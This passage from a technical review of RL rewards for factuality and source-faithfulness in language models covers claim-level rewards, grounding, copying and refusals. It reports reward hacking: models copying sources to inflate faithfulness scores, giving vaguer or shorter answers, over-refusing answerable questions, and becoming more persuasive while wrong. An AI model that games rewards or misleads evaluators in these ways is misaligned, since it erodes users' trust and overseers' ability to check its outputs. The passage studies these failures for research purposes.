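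| Start | Reward | FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | None | 46.8% | 68.5% | 61.4% | – |
| Base | FActScore | 54.8% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 54.7% |
| Base | KLCF | 61.2% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 94.6% |
| SFT | None | 48.7% | 76.0% | 40.3% | – |
| SFT | FActScore | 57.6% | 78.0% | 40.6% | 29.6% |
| SFT | FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 75.7% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
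| SFT | KLCF | 55.7% | 78.3% | 66.8% | 79.3% |

KLCF made answers both more accurate and more complete. When training started from the base model, the average response grew from about 100 tokens to 700. On LongWiki, another test of long answers, combining the truthfulness and checklist rewards raised precision from 43.5% to 55.2% and recall from 66.1% to 68.1%. The truthfulness reward alone raised precision to 72.4% but cut recall to 36.9%, while the checklist rewards alone barely changed either score.

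Li and colleagues say that training on FActScore consistently sacrifices recall for precision. In their results this happened on LongWiki, but recall rose slightly on LongFact and on a third test, Factory. A simple bonus for the number of claims achieved much of what KLCF did from the same starting point. The checklist's advantage over that bonus is therefore modest, although the lower cost is a benefit.

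The KLCF paper also claims that skipping SFT gives better results. Starting from the base model led to higher recall on all three tests that measure it, but starting from the SFT model led to higher precision on all three. The SFT data was reasoning text from another model, so the comparison is weak evidence about SFT on carefully selected facts. The 94.6% win rate looks less impressive because it was against a base model with ten examples in its prompt. Without KLCF, Qwen's own instruction-tuned model had a FActScore of 61.1%, about the same as KLCF achieved from the base model. Adding KLCF to the instruction-tuned model raised this to 65.0%, and LongFact recall from 41.2% to 68.6%.

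The truthfulness model gave the trained policy's claims an average score of about 0.95 by the end of training, while the external checks supported between 35% and 70% of its claims on the test prompts. The test prompts may be harder, so the gap doesn't prove that the policy was exploiting the reward. But the truthfulness model comes from the same base model as the policy, so the two may get the same facts wrong. Like Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, Li and colleagues report no separate tests of maths or coding.

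### Rewarding parts of an answer

All three methods give each answer one overall score, so GRPO pushes the answer's true and false claims in the same direction. RLFH, which Wen and colleagues proposed in 2024, checks each statement separately and converts the result into a reward for that statement's tokens. In the answer about Bellevue, training can then discourage "as a psychiatrist" without also discouraging "a philosopher and logician". This requires matching each extracted claim to the words it came from, which can introduce further errors.

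KnowRL, by Ren and colleagues (2025), adds a factuality reward for the model's reasoning to teach the model the limits of its knowledge. Like Li and Ng's FSPO, it mainly addresses questions with short answers that a developer can check against a reference. When a model writes a long answer, its reasoning may include many claims that the answer leaves out, so penalising every doubtful claim could discourage the model from considering possibilities it would later reject.

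### Confidence for each claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, let the model generate doubtful claims but filter them out before the final answer. Their version of Llama 3.1 8B first reasons about the question, then lists its claims with a confidence score for each. A program removes claims below a chosen threshold, and the model writes the final answer from the rest. Users can make answers more or less cautious by changing the threshold, without retraining the model.

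Training has four steps. SFT teaches the format, using the model's own outputs with corrected confidences. GRPO then rewards relevant claims that a checker can verify. DPO trains the confidences on pairs with the same claims, in which the preferred version has lower confidence in the false ones and higher confidence in the true ones. A final round of GRPO rewards accuracy with

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon),$$

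where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is true and 0 if it is false, and $\epsilon = 0.6$. Answers that fail the format or relevance checks score $-1$.

The reward scores each claim separately, adding 0.4 if it is true and subtracting 0.6 if it is false, so including a claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being true is above 60%. This also removes the advantage of answers with few claims, since an answer with 18 true claims and two false ones scores 6.0, while one with three true claims scores 1.2. Because longer lists can earn more, the relevance check is needed to stop the model from adding true but irrelevant claims.

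They train confidence separately because a combined reward led the model to state high confidence in everything. GRPO compares rollouts that contain different claims, so differences in reward mostly reflect the claims rather than the quality of the confidences. The DPO pairs avoid this problem by keeping the claims fixed.

The final system had an accuracy of 90.2% on LongFact and 65.9% on biographies, compared with 79.4% and 47.1% for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The last round of RL contributed little to this improvement. On biographies, accuracy was 51.5% after SFT, 49.2% after the first GRPO round, 64.7% after DPO and 65.9% after the last RL round. Since the DPO pairs differ only in their confidences, the gain from DPO probably comes from better filtering. The confidences still aren't very accurate. On biographies, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was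 0.189 for the final system, larger than the original model's 0.124.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) filter claims without RL. They check each step of a model's reasoning with VeriScore, label it reliable or unreliable, and have GPT-5 rewrite the answer to remove or soften whatever depends on unreliable steps. SFT on the labelled reasoning and rewritten answers teaches the model to label its own steps and adjust its answers accordingly. For smaller models, they add a distillation stage in which a larger model trained the same way corrects the smaller model's own outputs token by token.

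They also retrained four models with the VeriScore and Binary RAR rewards for comparison. The scores below are averages over five tests and combine precision with the number of supported claims, so a model can't score well by writing almost nothing.

| Model | No further training | RL, VeriScore | RL, Binary RAR | SFT with reliability labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
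| Qwen 3 8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The RL rewards helped Llama considerably but did almost nothing for the two smaller Qwen models, on which Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported large reductions in errors. The use of a combined score explains only part of the difference from the original results. In the original experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of its correct claims in biographies while cutting its total number of claims by more than half, which should raise the combined score noticeably. If 20 supported claims earned the maximum score for quantity, the combined score would rise from about 35 to 51. In the rerun, it rose from 39.9 to 40.1.

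Luo and colleagues used different training questions, and researchers often spend less effort tuning a rival method than their own, so the rerun doesn't refute the original result. It does suggest that the gains from these rewards depend on the training set-up. It also shows that SFT can compete with RL when its examples teach the model which of its own claims to leave out.

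## Rewards for staying faithful to supplied sources

Factuality rewards for long answers use documents, often ones the model isn't given, as evidence of what is true. When a model summarises a report or answers from search results, it is given the source text and its task is to report what that text contains. The verifier can still split the answer into claims, but it checks only whether the supplied text supports each one. This is easier because the verifier doesn't have to find evidence. However, a false answer can earn the full reward if the source is wrong, and the model can often raise its score by copying from the source.

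### A leaflet with the wrong date

Suppose a museum leaflet dates the first Moon landing to 1968 instead of 1969, and a user asks when the landing took place according to the leaflet. One rollout gives the answer "1968", which is faithful to the leaflet but false, so a faithfulness reward scores it 1 and a factuality reward scores it 0. Another gives "1969", which is true but not supported by the leaflet, so the scores are reversed. The two rewards therefore train the model in opposite directions.

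A third rollout answers, "The leaflet gives 1968, but the landing was in 1969." Most readers would prefer this answer, but the leaflet supports only the first of the answer's two claims, so its precision is one half. GRPO would give the three rollouts advantages of about $+1.22$, $-1.22$ and 0, which would reinforce the uncorrected error and leave the most helpful answer with no reward signal. A developer who wants the model to point out mistakes would have to check separately whether such corrections are true.

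Some rewards explicitly separate faithfulness to the source from correctness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), one scoring question is whether the context supports the answer, "regardless of whether it seems right or wrong". The method measures the probability that a model replies "yes".

### From human raters to entailment models

The first rewards for grounding came from human ratings. In 2021, OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and collected quotations to support its answers. OpenAI first trained it to imitate people doing this task, then had raters compare pairs of answers with their evidence and used their choices to train a reward model. DeepMind's GopherCite, from 2022, also learned by imitation before reward-based training and supported its answers with verbatim quotes. Quotes let raters check an answer without researching the topic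 themselves, but a quote can support a false answer.

An entailment model, which estimates the probability that a claim follows from a given text, can replace the rater. In 2023, Roit, Ferret and colleagues used entailment feedback as an RL reward for summaries. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that an entailment reward can make summaries more consistent with the source but less informative.

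### Training on false passages

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, included training examples in which the answer faithful to the passage is false. To build 10,000 examples, they took facts from Wikidata, replaced the true answer with a similar but false one in some cases, and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question for each fact. The model being trained earned a point if its short answer matched the passage, so it couldn't succeed on the altered examples by relying on memory.

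Even a strong model can fail to follow a supplied passage that contradicts the facts. On one test, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of questions correctly from memory, but followed such a passage only 47.5% of the time.

Exact matching can't check a long answer, so the researchers added a second reward. The model writes a long answer before the short one. The researchers then replace the passage with the long answer and ask the question again. The long answer earns a point if the model still gives the right short answer. This shows that the long answer contains the necessary fact, but the reward may not penalise unsupported sentences around that fact.

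SFT was tested as an alternative to RL, not as preparation for it. Averaged over 11 tests, accuracy for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B was 57.4% before training, 56.4% after SFT on the synthetic questions and 73.6% after RL. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 60.2%, 58.4% and 72.4%. SFT did the most damage on questions with real search results, where it lowered Llama's accuracy from 44.8% to 21.0%, while RL raised it to 51.7%. The RL model also learned to reason before answering, which may explain part of its advantage.

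When the researchers replaced the false passages with factual ones, average faithfulness in long answers fell from 74.6% to 69.7%. After training on the false passages, the model answered questions without a passage about as well as before, so the training didn't noticeably damage its memory. The experiment doesn't measure whether the trained model would warn a user that a passage is wrong.

### One training run for both kinds of hallucination

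In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues combined rewards for factual accuracy, faithfulness and refusal. They applied GRPO without a KL penalty to two already post-trained models, MiMo 7B and Qwen 3 4B, and added no SFT stage of their own.

For the data on memory errors, the researchers chose TriviaQA questions that MiMo answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, and had a model rewrite them as open-ended questions. For example, a question about who won the 2008 men's final at Wimbledon became a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain why people call him "The King of Clay". The judging model received the documents that came with the original question, but the policy did not.

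For grounding errors, they took 2,000 long texts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and had a model write a question about each. The questions asked for things like summaries, comparisons or the effects of an event. This time the policy could see the text. The same reward applied to both kinds of long answer:

$$R = R_{\text{claims}} - 0.2\,P_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,P_{\text{brevity}}.$$

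$R_{\text{claims}}$ is 1 if the documents support every claim and 0 otherwise. The penalties range up to 1, and $P_{\text{brevity}}$ is highest for an answer with no extra detail.

Short questions had a separate reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and $-0.2$ for a badly formatted one. In theory, a model should therefore answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 10%. A quarter of the maths problems had no answer.

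The table shows results before and after training for the version in which the model summarised its reasoning and the judge checked the summary. The grounding test, FACTS Grounding, consists of questions about a supplied document.

| Model | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: wrong | Grounding: claims supported | Grounding: claims per answer | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: claims per answer |
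| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo 7B | 36.5% → 45.9% | 61.5% → 27.9% | 85.2% → 94.0% | 14.2 → 5.4 | 19.1% → 27.2% | 19.7 → 11.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33.7% → 45.4% | 65.9% → 28.9% | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 |

Both kinds of hallucination fell, but much of the reduction came from refusals and shorter answers. On TriviaQA, the share of questions with neither a correct nor a wrong answer rose from at most 2% to about 26%. On SimpleQA, MiMo's wrong answers fell from 51.1% to 14.2%, while its correct answers rose only from 1.9% to 2.2%. In the grounding test, the average number of supported claims in MiMo's answers fell from about 12 to about five, and the average number of unsupported claims fell from about two to about 0.3.

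Like other all-or-nothing rewards, this one favours refusals and short answers. A refusal could receive 0.8 even with the full brevity penalty, while an answer with ten claims, each with a 95% chance of passing, would receive only 0.6 on average even without a penalty. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding answers for having as many claims as the original model's, which made them longer but less accurate. Rewarding answers judged more detailed than the original model's hardly increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judge marked down the original answers for their errors.

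GPT-OSS-120B both provided the training reward and scored the grounding test, so some of the gain on that test may reflect its biases as a judge. A different judge with web search scored the biographies, which also improved. The main runs used all the training data together, so they don't show how much the FineWeb questions contributed.

The refusals depended heavily on the prompt. In another experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model did not refuse any of the unanswerable questions. They recommend giving this instruction to every deployed model.

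### What SFT and RL add to citations

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) show the two stages more clearly in *DR Tulu*. They trained Qwen 3 8B as a deep research agent, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report with citations. SFT used about 16,000 examples of searching and answering, mostly from GPT-5. RL then scored reports against rubrics, which list points that a good answer should include. A stronger model wrote the rubrics from search results and updated them during training. Format, searching and citations earned smaller rewards.

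The table shows scores on a test of scientific questions. Citation precision measures whether citations support the claims they accompany, and citation recall measures how many claims have a supporting citation.

| Training | Rubric coverage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, with search tools | 42.8 | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| SFT | 81.4 | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| SFT, then RL | 92.4 | 90.5 | 71.6 |

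SFT contributed most of the improvement in coverage, while RL contributed about two thirds of the improvement in citations. RL also worked without SFT, but the resulting model scored lower on average across three tests than a model trained on 5% of the SFT data before RL. The model without SFT had the higher training reward, but Shao and colleagues suggest that reward hacking may be one reason for this mismatch.

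It's less clear which reward improved the citations. After 650 steps, the researchers split training into two runs, one with the citation reward and one without it. At step 1,300, the runs scored 86.4 and 86.7 on the scientific test, whose overall score includes both citation measures. The researchers conclude that the rubrics caused most of the general improvement. But both runs had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, and in the final run the researchers turned it back on at step 3,350 because citation quality was falling. The citation reward seems to help at the start and to prevent later decline.

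*MedAgent-R1* (2026) also checks a medical agent's grounding in both stages. A stronger model produces example searches and answers, and SFT uses only those with a correct final answer and claims that an entailment model rates as well supported. The SFT loss excludes the retrieved passages, so the agent learns to use documents without learning to reproduce them. This should reduce the risk of teaching it facts it doesn't know.

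### Real sources that don't support the claim

A citation can point to a real document that doesn't support the claim. HalluHard, a hallucination benchmark, counts this error separately from missing sources. Checking that the document exists can't prevent it, so the usual remedy is to compare each claim with the passage it cites. *MedAgent-R1* requires every claim to cite at least one retrieved passage and checks the claim only against the passages it cites, not against the other search results.

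*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also has a judge compare statements with cited passages, then combines support and format:

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\bar{F}_1 + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}.$$

$\bar{F}_1$ measures how well the citations support the answer. An answer whose citations are perfectly formatted but support nothing could still earn up to 0.4. The judge's instructions are also lenient, since "fully supported" requires only that *most* of the statement's information has support. The judge is also told that the statement and passage should be almost identical, which may encourage copying.

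Developers also have to decide how grounding should interact with correctness. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives a search agent credit for evidence only when its final answer is right:

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{answer}}\,R_{\text{evidence}}.$$

If $\alpha = 0.3$, a correct answer earns 0.7 without evidence and 1 with full evidence, while a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of its citations. *MedAgent-R1* reverses the condition and rewards a correct answer only if it passes the grounding check. When the retrieved documents are wrong or incomplete, a true answer still earns more than a false one under the first reward, but may earn nothing under the second.

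Rewarding correct answers without checking their grounding can make reasoning less faithful. In *GRACE* (2026), this reward improved the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning steps from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) proposes using a checker during training to compare each sentence of the reasoning with the context. If a sentence is unsupported, the method discards the reasoning from that point on and samples a new continuation.

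### Copying to look faithful

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), rewards based on human comparisons encouraged summarisation models to copy. The models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Models that had supervised training, with or without RL afterwards, copied less but were considerably less accurate.

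The arithmetic is simple. If a model copies a share $\rho$ of its sentences, and the passages support a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and $s_a$ of those it writes itself, its faithfulness score is

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

Pham and colleagues examined human-labelled answers and found that 12.2% of the sentences models wrote themselves lacked support, compared with 1.9% of those they copied. At those rates, a model that copies 40% of its sentences would score 0.919, measured as the share of sentences that are supported. Copying every sentence would raise the score to 0.981 without making the model's own writing more reliable.

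They trained Qwen 3.5 9B with this reward and with common defences against copying. In the table, "copied" is the share of words in verbatim runs of at least five words. The last column shows how many of the reference answers appear in the model's answer.

| Training | Faithfulness score | Copied | Words per answer | Refused | Reference answers included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
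| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 55.7 | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Every method improved the score, but the model's responses contained fewer of the reference answers than before. Plain GRPO produced short, mostly copied answers. The penalties reduced or prevented the extra copying, but the model refused more often and wrote more sentences that needed no evidence, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

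The proposed remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the question alone does not, and the model didn't mostly copy it. ASC then compares the sentence's credit with that of all the sentences in the group of rollouts. In one answer with three supported sentences, one was copied and another restated what the question implied. GRPO gave all three an advantage of $+0.5$, while ASC gave $+1$ to the remaining sentence and $-1$ to each of the other two.

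Across four models and five test sets, ASC reduced the median error rate of the models' own sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. In a smaller test with Llama 3.1 8B, human annotators found that the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

However, a simpler sentence-level reward, without the tests for copying and empty sentences, gave a slightly lower average error rate than ASC on three of the four models, but those models copied somewhat more and wrote fewer supported sentences of their own. The main benefit of ASC therefore seems to be that the model writes more in its own words, which matters less to users who prefer exact quotations. To reduce copying, Si and colleagues reward a complete long answer as well as the short one, and Shao and colleagues can add rubric items that penalise copied passages.

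### Refusing questions the documents answer

Faithfulness rewards can favour refusals even when the documents contain the answer, and the results for the copying penalty suggest that this happened. Pham and colleagues count refusals over all questions, including any that the passages don't answer. But the share of reference answers that appeared in the responses fell by 25 points, so many of the refusals probably replaced useful answers.

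ASC gives no credit for refusals, and it reduced the 9-billion-parameter model's refusal rate from 4.9% to 0.2% across the five test sets. As a result, the model also answered questions that the passages didn't cover, and in these cases the judge preferred the original model's refusals. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a separate reward for justified refusals.

It isn't always obvious whether a refusal is justified. In an example from Si and colleagues, a user asks what Greeks say when they break plates. Qwen 2.5 7B replied that the supplied passages didn't say. After training, it cited a description of a sitcom episode in which a character breaks plates and shouts "Opa!", and suggested that Greeks might say the same. The second answer is more helpful, but the sitcom doesn't establish what Greeks say, so the refusal was arguably more faithful.

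Training only on documents that contain the answer can't teach a model to recognise when the answer is missing. Si and colleagues built every question around an answer in the passage, and Wang and colleagues required their FineWeb questions to be fully answerable from the text. It would be better to pair the same question with documents that do and don't contain the answer, and reward a refusal only when the answer is missing.

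## Whether errors disappear or change form

A model's hallucination rate can fall because it answers more questions correctly, abstains more often, writes less, or makes errors that the checker doesn't count. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 correctly and 50 wrongly, and is then trained further in three different ways to produce models A, B and C.

| | Before | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
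| Correct | 50 | 50 | 35 | 60 |
| Wrong | 50 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Abstained | 0 | 30 | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 50% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 40% | 31% | 100% |
| Wrong, out of answers attempted | 50% | 29% | 36% | 40% |

A paper could report any of the last three rows as its hallucination rate. B scores better than A on the guessing rate (fifth row), even though B lost 15 correct answers and made no fewer errors. The lost answers improve B's score because they increase the rate's denominator. C scores no better than the original model on this measure, although it makes ten fewer errors.

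A is better than B on any reasonable view. Whether A is better than C depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong answer does $L$ times as much harm as a correct one does good, A scores $50 - 20L$ and C scores $60 - 40L$, so C is better than A only when $L$ is below 0.5. B is better than C only when $L$ is above 1.25.

To show that training actually reduced hallucination, a study has to compare the same model before and after training, on questions outside the training data, with the same prompt and the same permission to abstain. The grader should be different from the one that supplied the reward. Long answers should also contain about the same number of claims, at about the same level of detail. Under these conditions, the rate of wrong answers has to fall without a fall in the rate of correct answers.

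Even then, totals can hide changes in which questions a model answers correctly. A has 50 correct answers before and after training, but it may have lost ten of the original ones and gained ten others. Researchers can check this by sampling several answers to each question before and after training and comparing the results question by question. They can also instruct the trained model to guess whenever it would abstain. If B then gets its 15 lost answers right, training has made it abstain more often without removing the knowledge.

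Comparing B with a simple baseline would also help. If the original model abstained on 45 questions at random, about 27 correct and 27 wrong answers would remain, so B's 35 correct and 20 wrong answers show some ability to choose which questions to answer. A more demanding baseline would have the original model abstain whenever its token probabilities are low. RL for abstention is worthwhile only if it does better than this second baseline.

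### Abstaining on the wrong questions

Over-refusal is the best documented of these shifts, and its extent depends on the reward and the training run. Rewarding only correct answers produces something like C, while the one-point penalty in TruthRL produced something close to A. But in one of the runs for *KARL*, the same penalty made a model abstain on every question.

The choice of test questions can hide hallucination or exaggerate how much it has been reduced. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models 350 short questions. Some were about artworks and research papers that don't exist, while others, with the same wording, were about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models abstained more on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave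 some trace in the training data, so a guess has a chance of being right, whereas invented items leave none.

This matters for reward design because questions about invented items are the easiest unanswerable questions to make. A developer who rewards refusals on them and then tests on more of them could report a large improvement while the model still guesses about obscure papers. In the experiment, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with its thinking mode on than off, especially on obscure items, so a model can become more cautious where it needs to. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

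### Shorter and vaguer answers

Rewarding factual precision can produce answers with few claims, and counting the supported claims can reveal this. Vagueness is harder to detect. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of giving someone's exact date of birth correctly and a 90% chance of giving the right decade. If it writes "born in the 1920s" instead of "born on 12 March 1928", the answer still contains one claim. Its expected precision and expected number of supported claims both triple, although the model has learned nothing about the person.

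Whether it is a fault for a model to give a decade instead of an exact date depends on how likely it was to get the date right. The decade is the better answer if that chance was 30%, but at 95% it leaves out useful information. An evaluation that counts claims can't distinguish these cases.

Little direct evidence shows how often training makes claims vaguer. Pham and colleagues' experiments on copying come closest, since several kinds of training left fewer of the reference answers in the model's responses. However, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' model, trained with precision and relevance rewards, won slightly more than half of its comparisons with the original, which would be surprising if its claims had become much vaguer. A better test would list exact facts for each prompt and count how many the answer gives at full precision.

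Fan and colleagues check at most five randomly chosen claims from each response, and argue that this reduces the advantage of short, uninformative answers. Sampling stops long answers from dominating the average, but it doesn't remove that advantage, because a model that wrote five safe claims would still score better than one that wrote the same five and 15 riskier ones.

### False reasoning and invented tools

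A reward that checks only the final answer doesn't discourage errors in the steps before it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as a loss of information, because the evaluator gives the same score to many different behaviours. A valid proof and an invented argument that end in the same answer can earn the same reward. Yao and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which a wrong answer follows better reasoning.

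Better accuracy after reinforcement learning is weak evidence that a model's reasoning has become more grounded. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen image-and-text model on geometry problems with every diagram replaced by a blank image, so the model had to rely on the brief text and invent the rest. Its accuracy on normal problems, with their diagrams, still improved. Training with random diagrams also improved accuracy, and in some cases training on corrupted data improved it more than ordinary training did. Some of the rewarded rollouts contained sound reasoning about the text alongside the invented details.

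Invented tool calls are the clearest case of an error moving elsewhere. For each of 296 tools, Yin and colleagues wrote queries that could be answered only with that tool, then withheld it. In one test, the model had no tools and was asked for the missing one by name. In the other, it had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to explain that the necessary tool wasn't available. A judging model counted the responses in which the tested model made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

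They trained the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO on SynTool, a set of tasks that require tools. One version of the model called tools directly, while the other had to write out its thinking first. They then tried two remedies on the thinking version: an instruction not to use tools it hadn't been given, and DPO. The last column is the reward on held-out SynTool tasks.

| Training | Hallucinated, no tools | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
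| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL, acting directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL, thinking first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| RL, thinking first, with instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| RL, thinking first, then DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated with the reasoning step more than with RL in general. The two RL versions had the same data and settings, but the thinking version's reward rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the direct version. More successful training of any kind might have had the same effect. Comparing the direct version with an earlier checkpoint of the thinking version, at a reward of 0.28, would help distinguish the two explanations.

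RL on school maths problems also increased tool hallucination, so practice with tools can't be the whole cause. A general decline in following instructions can't fully explain the increase either, because the score of the model trained to think first fell only from 62.4 to 59.8 on a standard instruction-following test. Switching on the thinking mode of Qwen 3 8B, which leaves the weights unchanged, raised hallucination from 36.2% to 56.8% when the model was given an irrelevant tool. With no tools, it rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, or by about four queries.

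The no-tools test may also exaggerate the problem because its queries ask for tools by name. Such a request implies that the tool exists, and a model may go along with it. Ordinary users probably ask for tools by name less often.

Yin and colleagues claim in their abstract that reducing these hallucinations "unavoidably degrades utility", which is too strong a conclusion from one DPO run on one model. DPO did cut the task reward from 0.45 to 0.34, even though half of the design was meant to prevent passivity by preferring answers that used the right tool, when it was available, over refusals. But 0.34 is still well above the 0.22 the model started with. The final model is better than the original at using tools but worse at saying when it has none. Yin and colleagues didn't test RL that mixes in tasks with missing tools and rewards the model for declining them.

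### Errors that people miss

When people choose between answers, a model can earn more reward by being right or by being persuasive. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that RL from human feedback made a language model's wrong answers more convincing to evaluators with limited time, without making the model better at the tasks. As a result, the evaluators approved more wrong answers.

Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, studied a reward that didn't depend on human approval, using models that answer questions about images. They first measured how hard different false claims are to spot. Five volunteers judged each claim against its image, with 20 seconds to decide. A claim counted as an obvious hallucination if at least four of the five judged it correctly. It counted as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the median response took longer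 than 12 seconds. Calling a cloudy sky "clear and cloudless" is an obvious error, while calling a boat "wooden" is an elusive one when the image doesn't clearly show what the boat is made of.

They then trained models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Their own method, DAPO-V, gives a larger penalty for errors that people tend to miss. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores

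$$-\lambda w,$$

where $w$ is the share of volunteers who misjudged the original claim. The coefficient $\lambda$ rises when the weighted error rate is above a chosen limit and falls when it is below. With $\lambda = 1$, a mistake about the boat might cost 0.8 and a mistake about the sky nothing.

GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would cancel this weighting, so Pang and colleagues subtract the group mean without dividing.

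To test the effect on people, the researchers had one model describe images before and after training. Ten participants judged 100 erroneous sentences from each version without knowing which version had written them. The table also gives that model's accuracy on questions about obvious and elusive hallucinations.

| Training | Obvious: correct | Elusive: correct | Errors people caught | Time per sentence |
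| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.4% | 32.7% | 70.0% | 12.4 s |
| DAPO, correct answers only | 80.6% | 56.8% | 60.0% | 13.2 s |
| DAPO-V | 82.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% | 11.8 s |

After ordinary DAPO, people caught a smaller share of the remaining errors and took slightly longer. DAPO eliminated about 58% of the errors on obvious questions but only 36% on elusive ones, so more of the remaining errors were, proportionally, hard to spot. This change in the mix can lower the detection rate even if no individual error becomes more convincing, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model had learned to mislead people.

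People may also have been left with fewer undetected errors overall. The model's error rate across the whole question set fell from 39.3% to 22.7% with DAPO. If people had missed those errors at the same rates as in the descriptions, undetected errors per 100 answers would have fallen from about 12 to nine with DAPO, and to five with DAPO-V. This is only an illustration, since the questions and the descriptions were different tasks, but it shows that the remaining errors can be harder to detect without users being misled more often.

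The human test is small and covers one model. The detection rates include only sentences that contained an error, so they don't show how often participants rejected accurate sentences. The evidence that DAPO-V improves accuracy on hard-to-check questions is stronger, because it beat ordinary DAPO by 6 to 10 points on all three models. A fixed penalty achieved much of this gain on two models but hardly any on the third. The method also needs people to judge thousands of claims before training. For text, they would often have to look something up to judge a claim, which would take far longer than 20 seconds.

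### Errors that the verifier misses

If the verifier itself accepts some wrong answers, training can increase the reward while making the model worse. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer.) Let $p$ be the share of answers the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. As training continues, the reward $p$ rises while correctness falls when

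$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p},$$

where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost because accepted answers are increasingly wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because more answers are accepted. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 20% to 40%. The reward has improved by ten points, but correct answers have fallen from 40% to 36%.

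They also derive when the wrong share grows. Let $\bar{s}_G$, $\bar{s}_H$ and $\bar{s}_N$ be the directions in which a change of weights most increases the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. The wrong share grows when

$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0.$$

The term with $q$ is never negative, and for fixed directions it increases with $q$, so accepted errors get more reinforcement as they become more common. The other term is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. In a biography, for example, learning to write specific, confident sentences might increase the probability of true details, but increase the probability of false details even more when no web page contradicts them. If this second term is negative enough, it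 can reverse the growth in accepted errors.

SFT matters here because it helps set the starting point for reward-based optimisation. In a simple simulation, correctness improved throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning.

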